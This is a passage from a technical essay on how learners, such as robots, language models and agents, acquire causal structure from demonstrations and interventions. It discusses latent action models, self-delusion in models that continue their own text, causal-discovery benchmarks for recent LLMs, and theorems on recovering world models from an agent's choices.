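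Lee and colleagues compared this remedy with two alternatives on real robot recordings. The first alternative trains on pairs of recordings that show the same movement with different appearances, and uses the code from one recording to predict the next frame of its pair. The second replaces raw pixels with features from DINOv2, an image encoder that tends to respond to objects more than to backgrounds. In the table, an error of 1 means that predicting movement from the code is no better than always guessing the average movement. The last column shows how much more closely the swap-test prediction matches the swapped frame than the true one, so a positive number indicates leakage.

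| Training | Error in recovering the gripper's movement | Leakage (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary latent action model | 0.419 | +0.69 |
| With action labels | 0.120 | −3.95 |
| With paired recordings | 0.359 | −3.18 |
| With DINOv2 features | 0.315 | −3.36 |

All three remedies stopped the background from leaking into the code, but only the labels greatly improved how well the movement could be recovered. Keeping the background out is evidently not enough to make the code capture the action.

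Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, traced the problem more to what the forward model has to predict than to the networks' input. They rendered each frame of a simulated robot arm twice, once with moving videos in the background and once without. Both networks still received the frames with the videos, but the forward model had to predict the next frame without them. This change alone made the codes as good as those learned without any distractions.

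Nobody has a clean copy of a web video, but a program can approximate one. Fechner and colleagues use SAM 2.1, a general model for outlining objects, to mark the pixels that belong to the demonstrator. A person draws a box round the demonstrator in the first frame and the program follows it from there. The forward model's errors then count only within the outline:

‖M ⊙ (o′ − ô′)‖² / (number of pixels in the outline)

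Here ô′ is the predicted frame, M is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. Describing a tree in the code no longer reduces the error, so training does not favor including it. The networks still receive the whole scene as input, including objects that the robot is about to touch.

The table shows the resulting policies' scores with moving backgrounds, as a percentage of the demonstrator's score. The walking and running tasks use four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid, and the arm performs ten tasks.

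| Method | Walking and running | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary latent action model (LAPO) | 8% | 64% |
| With 128,000 action labels while learning the codes | 57% | 78% |
| Also predicting how the demonstrator's pixels move | 9% | 58% |
| Splitting the scene into objects and hiding the irrelevant ones | 5% | 83% |
| Counting errors only within the outline | 36% | 83% |

For the arm, outlining the robot almost made up for the moving background, without which LAPO scored 85 per cent. Fairly poor outlines also worked. In the walking and running tasks, outlining helped a lot but worked much less well than using action labels. In those tasks the camera drifts and the body changes colour, and an outline can't separate these changes from movement. Nikulin and colleagues make the same objection to segmentation, giving the example of changing light on a robot's arm.

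They suggest using a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. They give it each frame with a written prompt, and the forward model has to predict the vision-language model's internal representation of the next frame instead of the frame's pixels. The best prompt was an instruction to focus on the robot arm and the relevant object and not to describe the background. On the ten arm tasks, this raised the success rate up to sixfold. The ordinary method almost always failed in this version of the tasks, perhaps partly because the camera was farther back and showed more of the background.

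Newer vision-language models weren't reliably better. Molmo gave the best results and Gemma 3 the worst, behind the much older InstructBLIP. Nikulin and colleagues describe their method as unsupervised, but they chose the models and prompts by checking how well the codes predicted the true actions. They acknowledge that this may be impractical outside a test, and someone without labels might choose a worse prompt.

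DINOv2 did worse in this comparison than any of the main vision-language models, although it helped in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The backgrounds may explain the difference. An encoder that responds to objects is useful when the robot is the main thing moving, but the background videos in Nikulin and colleagues' experiment showed many other moving objects, including people. Without a prompt, the encoder cannot distinguish what the demonstrator controls from everything else that moves.

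### The labels that are still necessary

A learner needs some action labels because its codes have no names. With a perfect model of the television, it can identify which code changes the channel more often, but not which code corresponds to pressing the button. Schur shows that if the effects vary smoothly across a connected set of situations, each code keeps the same meaning throughout, so a few labels are enough to name them all, and one labelled press is enough for the television.

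Labels can also correct the minimum-volume rule. Suppose the learner has enough labelled moments from the two moderate viewers to estimate that they press 80 and 20 per cent of the time. It can then solve 0.8p + 0.2q = 0.74 and 0.2p + 0.8q = 0.26, whose only solution is the true pair, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1.

In practice, robots need more than one label, but not very many. Nikulin and colleagues got their sixfold gain with 16 labelled demonstrations per task and 5,000 unlabelled ones. On Fechner and colleagues' arm tasks, the decoder came close to its best performance with about 2,000 labelled moments, while LAPO needed nearly a hundred times as many. Cleaner codes greatly reduce the number of labels needed, at least in simulation. On the walking and running tasks, LAPO didn't produce a useful policy with any number of labels they tried. Lee and colleagues' remedies improved control only modestly.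 On a running task with a shifting camera and colours, the normalised score rose from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18.

Videos of people are harder to use because nobody can record a human hand's actions as robot commands, so the labels have to come from the robot. The system in *GeoLAM* (2026) learns its codes only from videos of people and then keeps the encoder fixed, but its policy still trains on robot demonstrations with recorded actions, as do the policies in *ReLAP* (2026). GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, trains on human videos with inferred codes alongside labelled robot data. According to the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), when robot data help shape the codes, transfer to new tasks and new robot bodies depends on the range of robot actions covered in training and on how reliably the system translates video into action. A robot whose labelled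 data contain only pushing and grasping may therefore infer a code for a person unscrewing a lid but have no matching command.

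## What language models learn from records of human action

Unlike a video, a written record often names the action. Someone who writes on a repair forum "I replaced the fuse and the radio came back on" reports an intervention and its result, but may leave out the burning smell that led them to the fuse.

A language model learns from such text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This is a form of behaviour cloning in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the demonstrator's action. The text can still contain much causal evidence. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental results are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them. But the writer may know things the text doesn't state, and this problem gets worse once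 the model starts writing its own text.

### When a model's own guess becomes evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes. A prize is equally likely to be in either box, and a frog is in the other. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The record shows which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but not what the demonstrator knew.

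A model trained on these records predicts the demonstrator's games correctly. It gives each door a probability of 0.5 and, once the demonstrator has picked door 1, works out where the prize must be:

P(prize at 1 | pick 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

Now the model plays the game itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks door 1 blindly. The record it is continuing now reads "door 1", just as it would if the demonstrator had made the choice. The model does the same calculation and predicts the prize with certainty, as it would have done after picking door 2. A blind pick should count as an intervention, which removes the demonstrator's probability of making that choice from the formula:

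P(prize at 1 | do(pick 1)) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

Ortega and colleagues call the error self-delusion. The demonstrator's knowledge is a hidden confounder, like the sound of the lift that the deaf robot couldn't hear. With a single choice, the error doesn't lower the model's chance of winning a prize, because no policy without that knowledge can win more than half the time. The error matters when the model gets several tries and could learn from the results.

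Ortega and colleagues use five gambling machines to show how a model can go wrong by treating its own choices as a demonstrator's. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The demonstrator picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on one of the other machines as on the best one, so the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. But if the model treats its choice as the demonstrator's, it also counts that choice as evidence, because the demonstrator is six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it is the best. Together, the two factors double the odds that machine 3 is the best, so the probability rises to 0.33 despite the loss.

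A model that reasoned this way settled on a wrong machine in two of three simulated runs. In one of those runs, it played the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. In three other runs, the model treated its past choices as interventions, and it tried more machines at first and then mostly played the best one.

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know the answer, so the guess makes Maxwell more probable in the sentences that follow, and the model repeats the mistake.

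*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this account. In long tasks, models made more mistakes when the text already contained their own mistakes, and larger models were no better in this respect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have the problem. The hidden variable may be the writer's carefulness more than any particular fact, since text with many errors usually comes from someone who will make more.

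A demonstrator's skill can mislead a model in another way. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. A model trained on their games and asked to produce a winning one therefore starts with a heart two times in three. It would follow a first diamond with two more and win, but it learned how to start from players who usually fail to do that.

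### Training on the model's own choices

To correct self-delusion, Ortega and colleagues use a training method they call counterfactual teaching. At each step the model makes its own choice, and the record continues with that choice and its real result. A demonstrator who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability of that answer. In the door game, the model's blind choice of door 1 now leads to the prize only half the time, so the model learns to give the prize a probability of 0.5 after that choice.

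Counterfactual teaching resembles DAgger, but it remains necessary as long as a confounder is hidden, while DAgger becomes less useful as the learner gets better at reproducing the demonstrator's choices.

The method also needs a demonstrator during training, and Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem. If the model picks door 1 in a game where the demonstrator opened door 2, the recording doesn't show what the model would have found. Switching to a recording that begins with door 1 doesn't help, because in that game the prize was behind door 1.

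Douglas and colleagues show that a model does not need the demonstrator if it can try out its choices. They trained a small model on games in which a player sets 15 switches to open a padlock. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five varied. The demonstrators always knew the code, so the model learned to expect the lock to open once the last switches had moved. Douglas and colleagues then let the model play and trained it further on its own games, with failures labelled as such. A measure of the gap between its predictions and the true probability of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

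The model's rate of finding the code barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The extra training had removed its false confidence but couldn't supply the five missing settings. The demonstrations were still useful, because a model trained only on random play found the code 0.05 per cent of the time.

Such training also works in the card game. If the model trains only on its own wins, each round doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on its own answers using people's ratings. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may improve models partly by reducing both errors.

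A model needs no correction if the record contains everything the demonstrator's choices depended on. If each game began with a note giving the prize's location, the demonstrator's pick would add no information, and the model would reach the same answer whether it treated the pick as evidence or as an intervention. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible whenever the observations reveal nearly all the hidden facts.

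### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A demonstrator who starts out ignorant causes no trouble either, because they have no hidden knowledge for their choices to reveal. Someone who doesn't know where the prize is might listen at both doors for the frog and then open the quiet one. A model can clone this procedure and choose a door in a new game based on what it hears.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to experiment in this way. Each episode had a new causal graph connecting five variables, A to E. A demonstrator program set each variable in turn and recorded what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used the results to choose the best action. The model, a transformer (the type of network that most language models use), learned to imitate the demonstrator's actions and never acted during training.

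In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly, so the model can't have memorised a link from D to E. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The model now ran its own experiments, and it earned close to the highest possible reward. It chose the best action more often than simple rules such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value of E or following correlations.

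A second experiment had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The model correctly experimented on combinations of variables it had never seen a demonstrator test. Here too, the demonstrator's tests followed from what was in the record, so this result doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues. Lampinen and colleagues describe their work as complementary.

Explanations mattered more in a harder task with images. The model had to pick up the object that was the odd one out in colour, shape or texture, without knowing which of the three counted in that episode. It could first use a "magic wand" to change an object's features and see whether picking it up brought a reward. During training, the model also had to predict a written explanation of each result, such as that shape counted and this object was the only square one. Models that didn't predict explanations learned the task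 less easily.

The explanations could even determine which feature the models used when the demonstrations left this ambiguous. In another set of recordings, the rewarded object always differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards alone couldn't show which feature mattered. In later tests, where a different object was unique in each feature, models trained to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, while those trained to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. A writer's commentary can therefore add a lot to a record of actions, but a wrong explanation would presumably have influenced the models just as strongly.

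Lampinen and colleagues also gave a written version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which two of the three features mattered, and the test used the third. Chinchilla succeeded when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but couldn't generalise to the third feature without them. The researchers chose the examples that worked best on the first two features, so an ordinary user's prompt might have worked less well.

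The paper acknowledges that its causal graphs were small and had no loops, and that the range of possible experiments was narrow. It doesn't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and it predicts that models that also train by acting will learn more robust strategies. The demonstrators in the causal-graph experiments were also ideal experimenters, whereas much of what people write about causes comes from those who tried one thing and stopped when it worked.

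### Whether models discover anything or only pass it on

In the same year, *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compared language models with children and reached a more sceptical conclusion. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument as saying that language models perform "cultural transmission", which means they collect and pass on what people have already found out rather than discover new causal structure.

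Tests from that period gave this view some support. According to Alderete and colleagues, Kosoy and others found in 2022 that GPT-3 and PaLM couldn't infer causal structure from observations. Jin and others found in 2024 that 17 language models, including GPT-4, did little better than guessing on pure causal inference problems. Chi and others found that performance dropped sharply on causal questions about material newer than the models' training data. A model that mostly retrieves known facts would produce such results. But Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik included the word "(yet)" in their subtitle, and their conclusion is best read as applying to the models of 2023.

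The link from D to E is the most direct reply to the sceptical view, because the model found it by experiment and couldn't have retrieved it. The model did copy the method it used, as a sceptic could point out, but people also learn from others how to run a controlled trial, and we don't usually consider their findings second-hand. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test the harder question of whether a model can come up with a kind of experiment or explanation that its training data don't contain.

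Another reply concerns how well models reason. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave people and four language models problems in which two causes share an effect, as rain and a sprinkler can both wet a lawn. GPT-4o and Claude treated one cause as less likely when told the other was present, which is called "explaining away", while GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro didn't. However, the problems supplied the causal graph, so they tested how well the models use causal knowledge, not whether they can discover it.

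A later version of the sceptical view concerns what happens after training. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", because engineers choose the data and do the retraining. They add that systems trained purely by observation struggle to tell correlation from causation. The claim about deployed models is fair for their stored parameters, which usually stay fixed in use. But it leaves out what a model can find out within one session, as Lampinen and colleagues' model did with each new graph. That information is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves it.

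### Machines that light up for certain objects

Researchers who want to test discovery need a causal structure that nobody has written about. Developmental psychologists have used one since 2000, a machine that lights up when certain objects, called "blickets", are on it. In some versions any single blicket turns it on, and in others it takes two together. Adults who only watch demonstrations tend to assume that one is enough, even when the evidence favours two, while preschoolers are more open to both rules. Alderete and colleagues report that in 2025 GX-Chen and others found the same bias in language models as in adults.

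In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let people and models run their own tests. The researchers include Gopnik and Yiu, two of the three sceptics of 2023. Learners had to find out which of four objects worked and whether the machine needed one or both. The researchers renamed the blickets "nexioms" to make knowledge of earlier studies less useful. The table shows how often each learner got everything right, out of 51 adults or 24 trials of a model for each rule.

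| Learner | Any one is enough | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules, although each model's 24 trials were six arrangements repeated four times. When they got the harder rule right, GPT-5 and the adults needed about the same number of tests (10.4 and 11.2 on average). Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models remain below the top human participants, but they defined this group as the people who got everything right, so a single failure put a model below them.

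The study also shows that people can learn less by watching tests than by choosing them. Another group of adults saw the same tests that the first group had chosen, with the same results. When the machine needed both objects, 45 per cent of these observers identified the right pair, compared with 69 per cent of those who had chosen the tests. A third group proposed tests but then saw results from somebody else's, and only 12 per cent of them found the pair. Choosing a test apparently helps when the learner sees its result, perhaps because the result then answers a question the learner already had.

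Alderete and colleagues varied the program around a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the most important condition, they changed the machine's rule partway through without telling the model. One design gave the model only a description of the task. A second led it through four stages, in which it tested single objects, tested combinations, weighed the evidence and checked its conclusion. A third added monitors that checked for signs that the model's current set of explanations was inadequate, and that could add a new stage to the procedure.

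Over 1,085 trials, the four stages accounted for 94 per cent of the gain in accuracy. The monitors mainly kept the model from fixing on the old rule too early. Neither the stages nor the monitors reliably helped when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time.

Alderete and colleagues describe the monitors as a way to expand the set of hypotheses the model can consider. However, the designers wrote one monitor specifically to check whether a rule that used to work had stopped working, which is what happened in the main test. The model therefore didn't have to think of this possibility on its own. The experiment is better evidence that a good procedure improves a model's experiments than that a model can invent a new kind of hypothesis.

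### Current models, which also learn by acting

Chinchilla was a purely passive learner, but developers train the leading models of late 2026 first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning on the models' own answers and actions. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of tasks for such training, includes blicket puzzles. A recent model's success at experimenting therefore doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone, and a high score on a familiar puzzle may partly reflect practice.

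*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) reported a test with unfamiliar systems whose variables had random names. A model could pay to observe a system or to set some of its variables, and had to distinguish the direct causes of one outcome from the indirect ones. For example, if a heater warms a room and the warmth melts some ice, turning on the heater melts the ice, but not if somebody keeps the room's temperature fixed. Only a controlled experiment that holds the temperature fixed shows that the heater isn't a direct cause.

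GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and identified the exact set of causes every time. Three other models ran controlled experiments only after Liu and colleagues gave them a five-step procedure, and then found the exact set of causes in 87, 73 and 40 per cent of cases. The difficulty was mostly in choosing which experiments to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 14 of 15 cases when the researchers supplied results from controlled experiments, but in only 9 of 15 when the supplied experiments had left the other variables free to change.

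Every variable in that benchmark was visible. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is harder because it includes hidden causes and misleading records. A production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has started to perform badly, and the model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. The system has about 25 controls with realistic names, but the researchers assigned their effects at random. A model that relies on what people have written about greenhouses will often be wrong, so the task separates discovery from transmission fairly well.

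The table shows how often Chen and colleagues accepted both the repair and the explanation. The last column shows results on a different set of problems, in which the question already stated what to compare.

| Model | Repair and explanation accepted | Answers to stated questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | below 4% | 96% |

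Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could nearly always answer a causal question they were given, but seldom worked out for themselves what to ask. The program that ran the two GPT models divided the work into separate stages, which probably explains part of their low scores in the last column. On a related set of problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 41 per cent with that program and 77 per cent with a simpler one. Every model did badly on systems with two independent faults. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair for only 6 per cent of these systems, and GPT-6.1 Sol for none.

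Somewhat older models can also do worse than a conventional program. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) measured how accurately each method recovered the arrows of a causal graph with a limited number of interventions. A standard causal discovery algorithm scored 42.7 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7 per cent, GPT-5.4 scored 22.9 per cent and random graphs scored 23.6 per cent. The researchers treat these first results mainly as a check on the benchmark.

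*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) examined how investigations fail by having seven models experiment on simulated gene networks. Each network had 20 genes with invented names and one hidden fault. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty to health but identified the fault in only 55 per cent of them. It could often compensate for a fault by changing a gene further along the chain, much as an emulator can reproduce a result without knowing how the demonstrator got it.

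Where experiments could distinguish the true fault from its rivals, the models ran at least one such experiment in 91 per cent of sessions. In those sessions they named the right fault only 30 per cent of the time, so too little evidence wasn't the main problem. Gogleva and colleagues then gave all seven models the same records of experiments. When the researchers also supplied two possible faults and the results each would produce, the models picked the right fault 88 to 100 per cent of the time. When the models had to work out those results themselves, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 per cent.

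## Testing whether causal structure has been learned

Gogleva and colleagues could check their models' answers because they had built the gene networks and knew where each fault was. Someone who trains a learner from demonstrations must first decide what to check. In practice, a learner knows a device's causal structure if it can predict the results of interventions, including ones the demonstrator never made, and use those predictions to reach a goal.

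Accuracy on held-out demonstrations measures only how well the learner predicts the demonstrator in the demonstrator's usual situations. The driving network with access to the car's history predicted the demonstrator better than the one without, but drove worse. Success at the task doesn't show that the learner has found the causal structure either, since someone can copy the lift attendant perfectly without finding out that the button doesn't work.

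### Five tests

A tester can run the first three of these tests while the demonstrator is still in charge and the learner only makes suggestions.

1. Change an input that should not matter, and leave everything else alone. If the learner's action changes, it relies on something correlated with the demonstrator's action, which is causal confusion.
2. Change an input that should matter. If the action stays the same, the learner can't detect the real cause or has found a substitute for it. A learner that always does the same thing would pass the previous test but fail here.
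3. Give the learner a new goal that depends on the same mechanism. If it carries on as before, it has probably copied a policy without learning what the actions do, although it may just have misunderstood the instruction.
4. Remove the demonstrator, or bring in someone with different habits. If the learner can't cope alone, it was taking its cue from the demonstrator, or the demonstrator was contributing something that nobody recorded. If it expects the same action to have a different effect when someone else performs it, it has linked the effect to the person.
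5. Let the learner intervene at random moments, and write down its predictions beforehand. An effect that fails to appear, or goes the wrong way, suggests a confounder or a reversed arrow. An effect of the wrong size suggests that the arrow is right but the learner has misjudged its strength.

### The tests applied to a water tank

This example and its numbers are invented. A demonstrator keeps the water in a tank close to a 50-centimetre mark by opening a tap when the level is below the mark and shutting it when it is above. The level rises with the tap open at the same rate as it falls with the tap shut. The water comes through a long hose, so the level takes 10 minutes to respond. The demonstrator therefore changes the setting only once every 20 minutes. A green lamp shows whether the tap is open.

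Four learners suggest a setting every minute. Two repeat the last setting, which one learns by looking at the lamp and the other by watching the demonstrator. They are a minute late at each change, so they are right 19 minutes out of 20. The other two use the water level, which they misread 5 per cent of the time, and only one of these knows what the tap does. The table shows how often each learner gives the right setting or, in the last row, the right prediction.

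| Test (invented numbers) | Follows the lamp | Follows the demonstrator | Cloned from the level | Knows what the tap does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out recordings | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The lamp goes on and off at random | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The tester moves the level across the mark | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| The new goal is 80 centimetres | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| The demonstrator leaves for good | about 0% | about 0% | 95% | 95% |
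| The tap opens and shuts at random, and the learner predicts the level | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The recordings don't distinguish the four learners. Once the demonstrator leaves, the two that repeat the last setting never adjust the tap again, and the tank overflows or runs dry. The clone could keep the tank from overflowing or running dry for years, but it couldn't help someone who wanted to raise the water level.

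The last test can also reveal a mistake that the tester shares. Suppose the tap is a dummy and an automatic pump fills the tank whenever the level is low. A learner that believes the tap fills the tank would still get the same marks in the first five rows from a tester who believed it too. Only opening and shutting the tap at random would show that it doesn't affect the water level.

Published experiments often combine several of these tests. Nair, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Induction from Visual Observations for Goal Directed Tasks*, put a simulated robot in a house with unfamiliar wiring. The robot tries the switches, infers a graph of which switch controls which light, and then has to produce a given pattern of lighting. Nair and colleagues score the graph separately from the lighting, so they can tell whether a robot that fails has misunderstood the wiring or planned badly.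 After practice on as few as 50 wiring patterns, their method worked well on new ones.

That robot learned from its own actions. *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) tested whether a learner could watch first and act afterwards. In a small simulated room, one of three buttons opens a door, and the correct button changes from round to round. For 20 steps, the learner can only watch a white block bounce between the buttons. It then has ten steps to get out by moving its own block, which is too few to try every button. After about 200,000 rounds of training, it went to the right button and then to the door on most attempts. The white block moved at random, so its collisions with the buttons served as experiments, and the learner did not copy its path. Learning from an event that no agent started is the highest level of Woodward's scale. But the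 room and the type of puzzle never changed, so the learner may have acquired only a rule for this room.

### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

All these tests rely on behaviour. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that stays close to optimal under enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their proof includes a procedure for recovering the model from the agent's choices.

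The argument is easiest to follow with two variables and, again, invented numbers. A caretaker keeps goods in a cellar that has a pump. The pump stops on half of all nights. The cellar floods on 80 per cent of those nights and 10 per cent of the others, or 45 per cent overall. The record would be the same whether the cellar floods because the pump has stopped or the pump stops because water has got into it.

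Every evening, without seeing the pump or the cellar, the caretaker decides whether to carry the goods upstairs. Carrying them incurs a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 4 if there is a flood, so it is worth doing when the chance of a flood is above 0.25.

Suppose the caretaker hears that somebody will switch off the pump tonight. The chance of a flood is now 80 per cent if a stopped pump causes floods, and still 45 per cent if it doesn't. The caretaker carries the goods upstairs in both cases, so an observer learns nothing about the pump from this choice. The observer can learn more if two interventions are mixed, so that somebody switches off the pump with probability q and otherwise seals the cellar so that it stays dry. The caretaker knows q but not which of the two will happen. If p is the chance of a flood after somebody switches off the pump, the overall chance is q × p. The observer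 raises q from zero until the caretaker starts carrying the goods, which happens when q × p reaches 0.25, and calculates p = 0.25/q.

The observer does the same to find the chance of a flood when somebody keeps the pump running. If that chance is low, the caretaker would leave the goods in the cellar anyway, so the alternative has to be flooding the cellar on purpose.

| What somebody does to the pump | If a stopped pump causes floods | If floods stop the pump |
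|---|---|---|
| Switches it off | choice changes at q = 0.31, so p = 0.80 | choice changes at q = 0.56, so p = 0.45 |
| Keeps it running | choice changes at q = 0.83, so p = 0.10 | choice changes at q = 0.56, so p = 0.45 |

In the middle column, p depends on the pump, so the pump affects flooding. The observer learns this just by watching somebody carry goods. In the last column, the pump does not affect flooding. The choices can't show that floods stop the pump, because in that case the pump does not affect the goods, and the theorem covers only variables that affect the agent's utility.

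Real agents make mistakes, and Richens and Everitt allow for this with a limit on regret, the expected utility an agent loses by not making the best choice. If the caretaker's regret can be as high as 0.1, the choice could change between q = 0.28 and q = 0.34, and the observer can only say that p is between 0.73 and 0.89. In general, the error in such estimates grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small, and weak arrows may be missing from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough for choosing with low regret.

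The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent has low regret under every intervention that changes a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions. The agent also knows which change has been made.
- The observer knows the agent's utility function and which variables there are, including all common causes. The agent doesn't have to see them all.
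- The agent's decision has no effect on the variables that matter to its utility, just as carrying goods upstairs has no effect on the water.
- No single decision is best in every environment.
- The environment isn't one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which a variable's effects on expected utility cancel exactly.

Hardly any real agent fully meets the first assumption. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model, which seems reasonable. The assumption about utility also affects the estimate. An observer who thought the caretaker's threshold was 0.2 instead of 0.25 would calculate p as 0.64 instead of 0.80, but would still see the difference between the pump's two settings.

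The third assumption rules out most of the demonstrations in earlier sections, since people usually pour liquids and press buttons to change something. Richens and Everitt thought the assumption served mainly to simplify the proof. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when the decision does affect those variables.

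### New goals in an unchanged environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent whose goals change while its environment stays the same. Its method infers a model of the world from the agent's policy and goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model of the world.

The test gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a coworker at the nursery has to pour the blue liquid on 100 batches of flowers, and must commit beforehand to either the goal that at most k batches recover or the goal that more than k do. If the liquid works 85 per cent of the time, a coworker who knows this will choose "more than k" when k is below about 85 and "at most k" when it is above.

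Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the observer's estimate. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1. With δ = 0.75, it is at most 0.2, so even an agent that often fails at long tasks can reveal a lot about these probabilities. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only pursues goals settled by its next step, its policy guarantees nothing about them.

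A test of the method used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result applies only when the agent sees the whole state of its environment. It also shows only that the policy contains the information, and an agent might never use it to plan.

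Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. If the pump and the flooding change within the same time step, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next will nearly always fit a causal arrow in either direction between them. An agent could use these probabilities to plan for any goal and still not know what would happen if somebody tampered with the pump. A learner that passes the test with a new goal therefore still needs to be tested with interventions.

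*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes some of the stricter assumptions. The agent can choose at random, and needs to do well only on average across the goals. If it sees only part of its environment, it must remember enough to tell apart histories that call for different bets. The resulting guarantee is weaker. In Richens and colleagues' formula, longer goals can make the error as small as we like, but Nayebi's limit on the error includes a term for the agent's average shortfall that longer goals do not remove.

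Nayebi also shows that even exact knowledge of what interventions do leaves some causal questions open. If half of the flowers recover with a liquid and half recover without it, the liquid may do nothing, or it may save half of them and kill the other half. No theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent has learned a distinction that its goals never test, so an agent's competence is mainly evidence that it has learned about the parts of the world its tasks depend on.

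### What this means for someone watching a demonstrator

An observer learns more from one agent adapting to many changes than from many repetitions in one setting. Suppose the caretaker carries the goods upstairs whenever the chance of a flood is above 25 per cent. On ordinary evenings the chance is 45 per cent, so the caretaker always carries them. A hundred such evenings show only that the caretaker thinks a flood has more than a 25 per cent chance. But suppose that one evening there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody will switch off the pump, and that otherwise somebody will seal the cellar. If a stopped pump causes floods, the chance of a flood is 32 per cent and the caretaker carries the goods. If it doesn't, the chance is 18 per cent and the caretaker leaves them. The observer can therefore tell from that evening's choice whether a stopped pump causes floods.

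This only works if the caretaker is right about the pump. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent's choices are close to optimal only according to its own model of the world, their method recovers that model, whether or not it is true. The observer therefore also has to check that the agent's choices turn out well after each change, instead of assuming that the agent is knowledgeable.

### Learning from others about new objects

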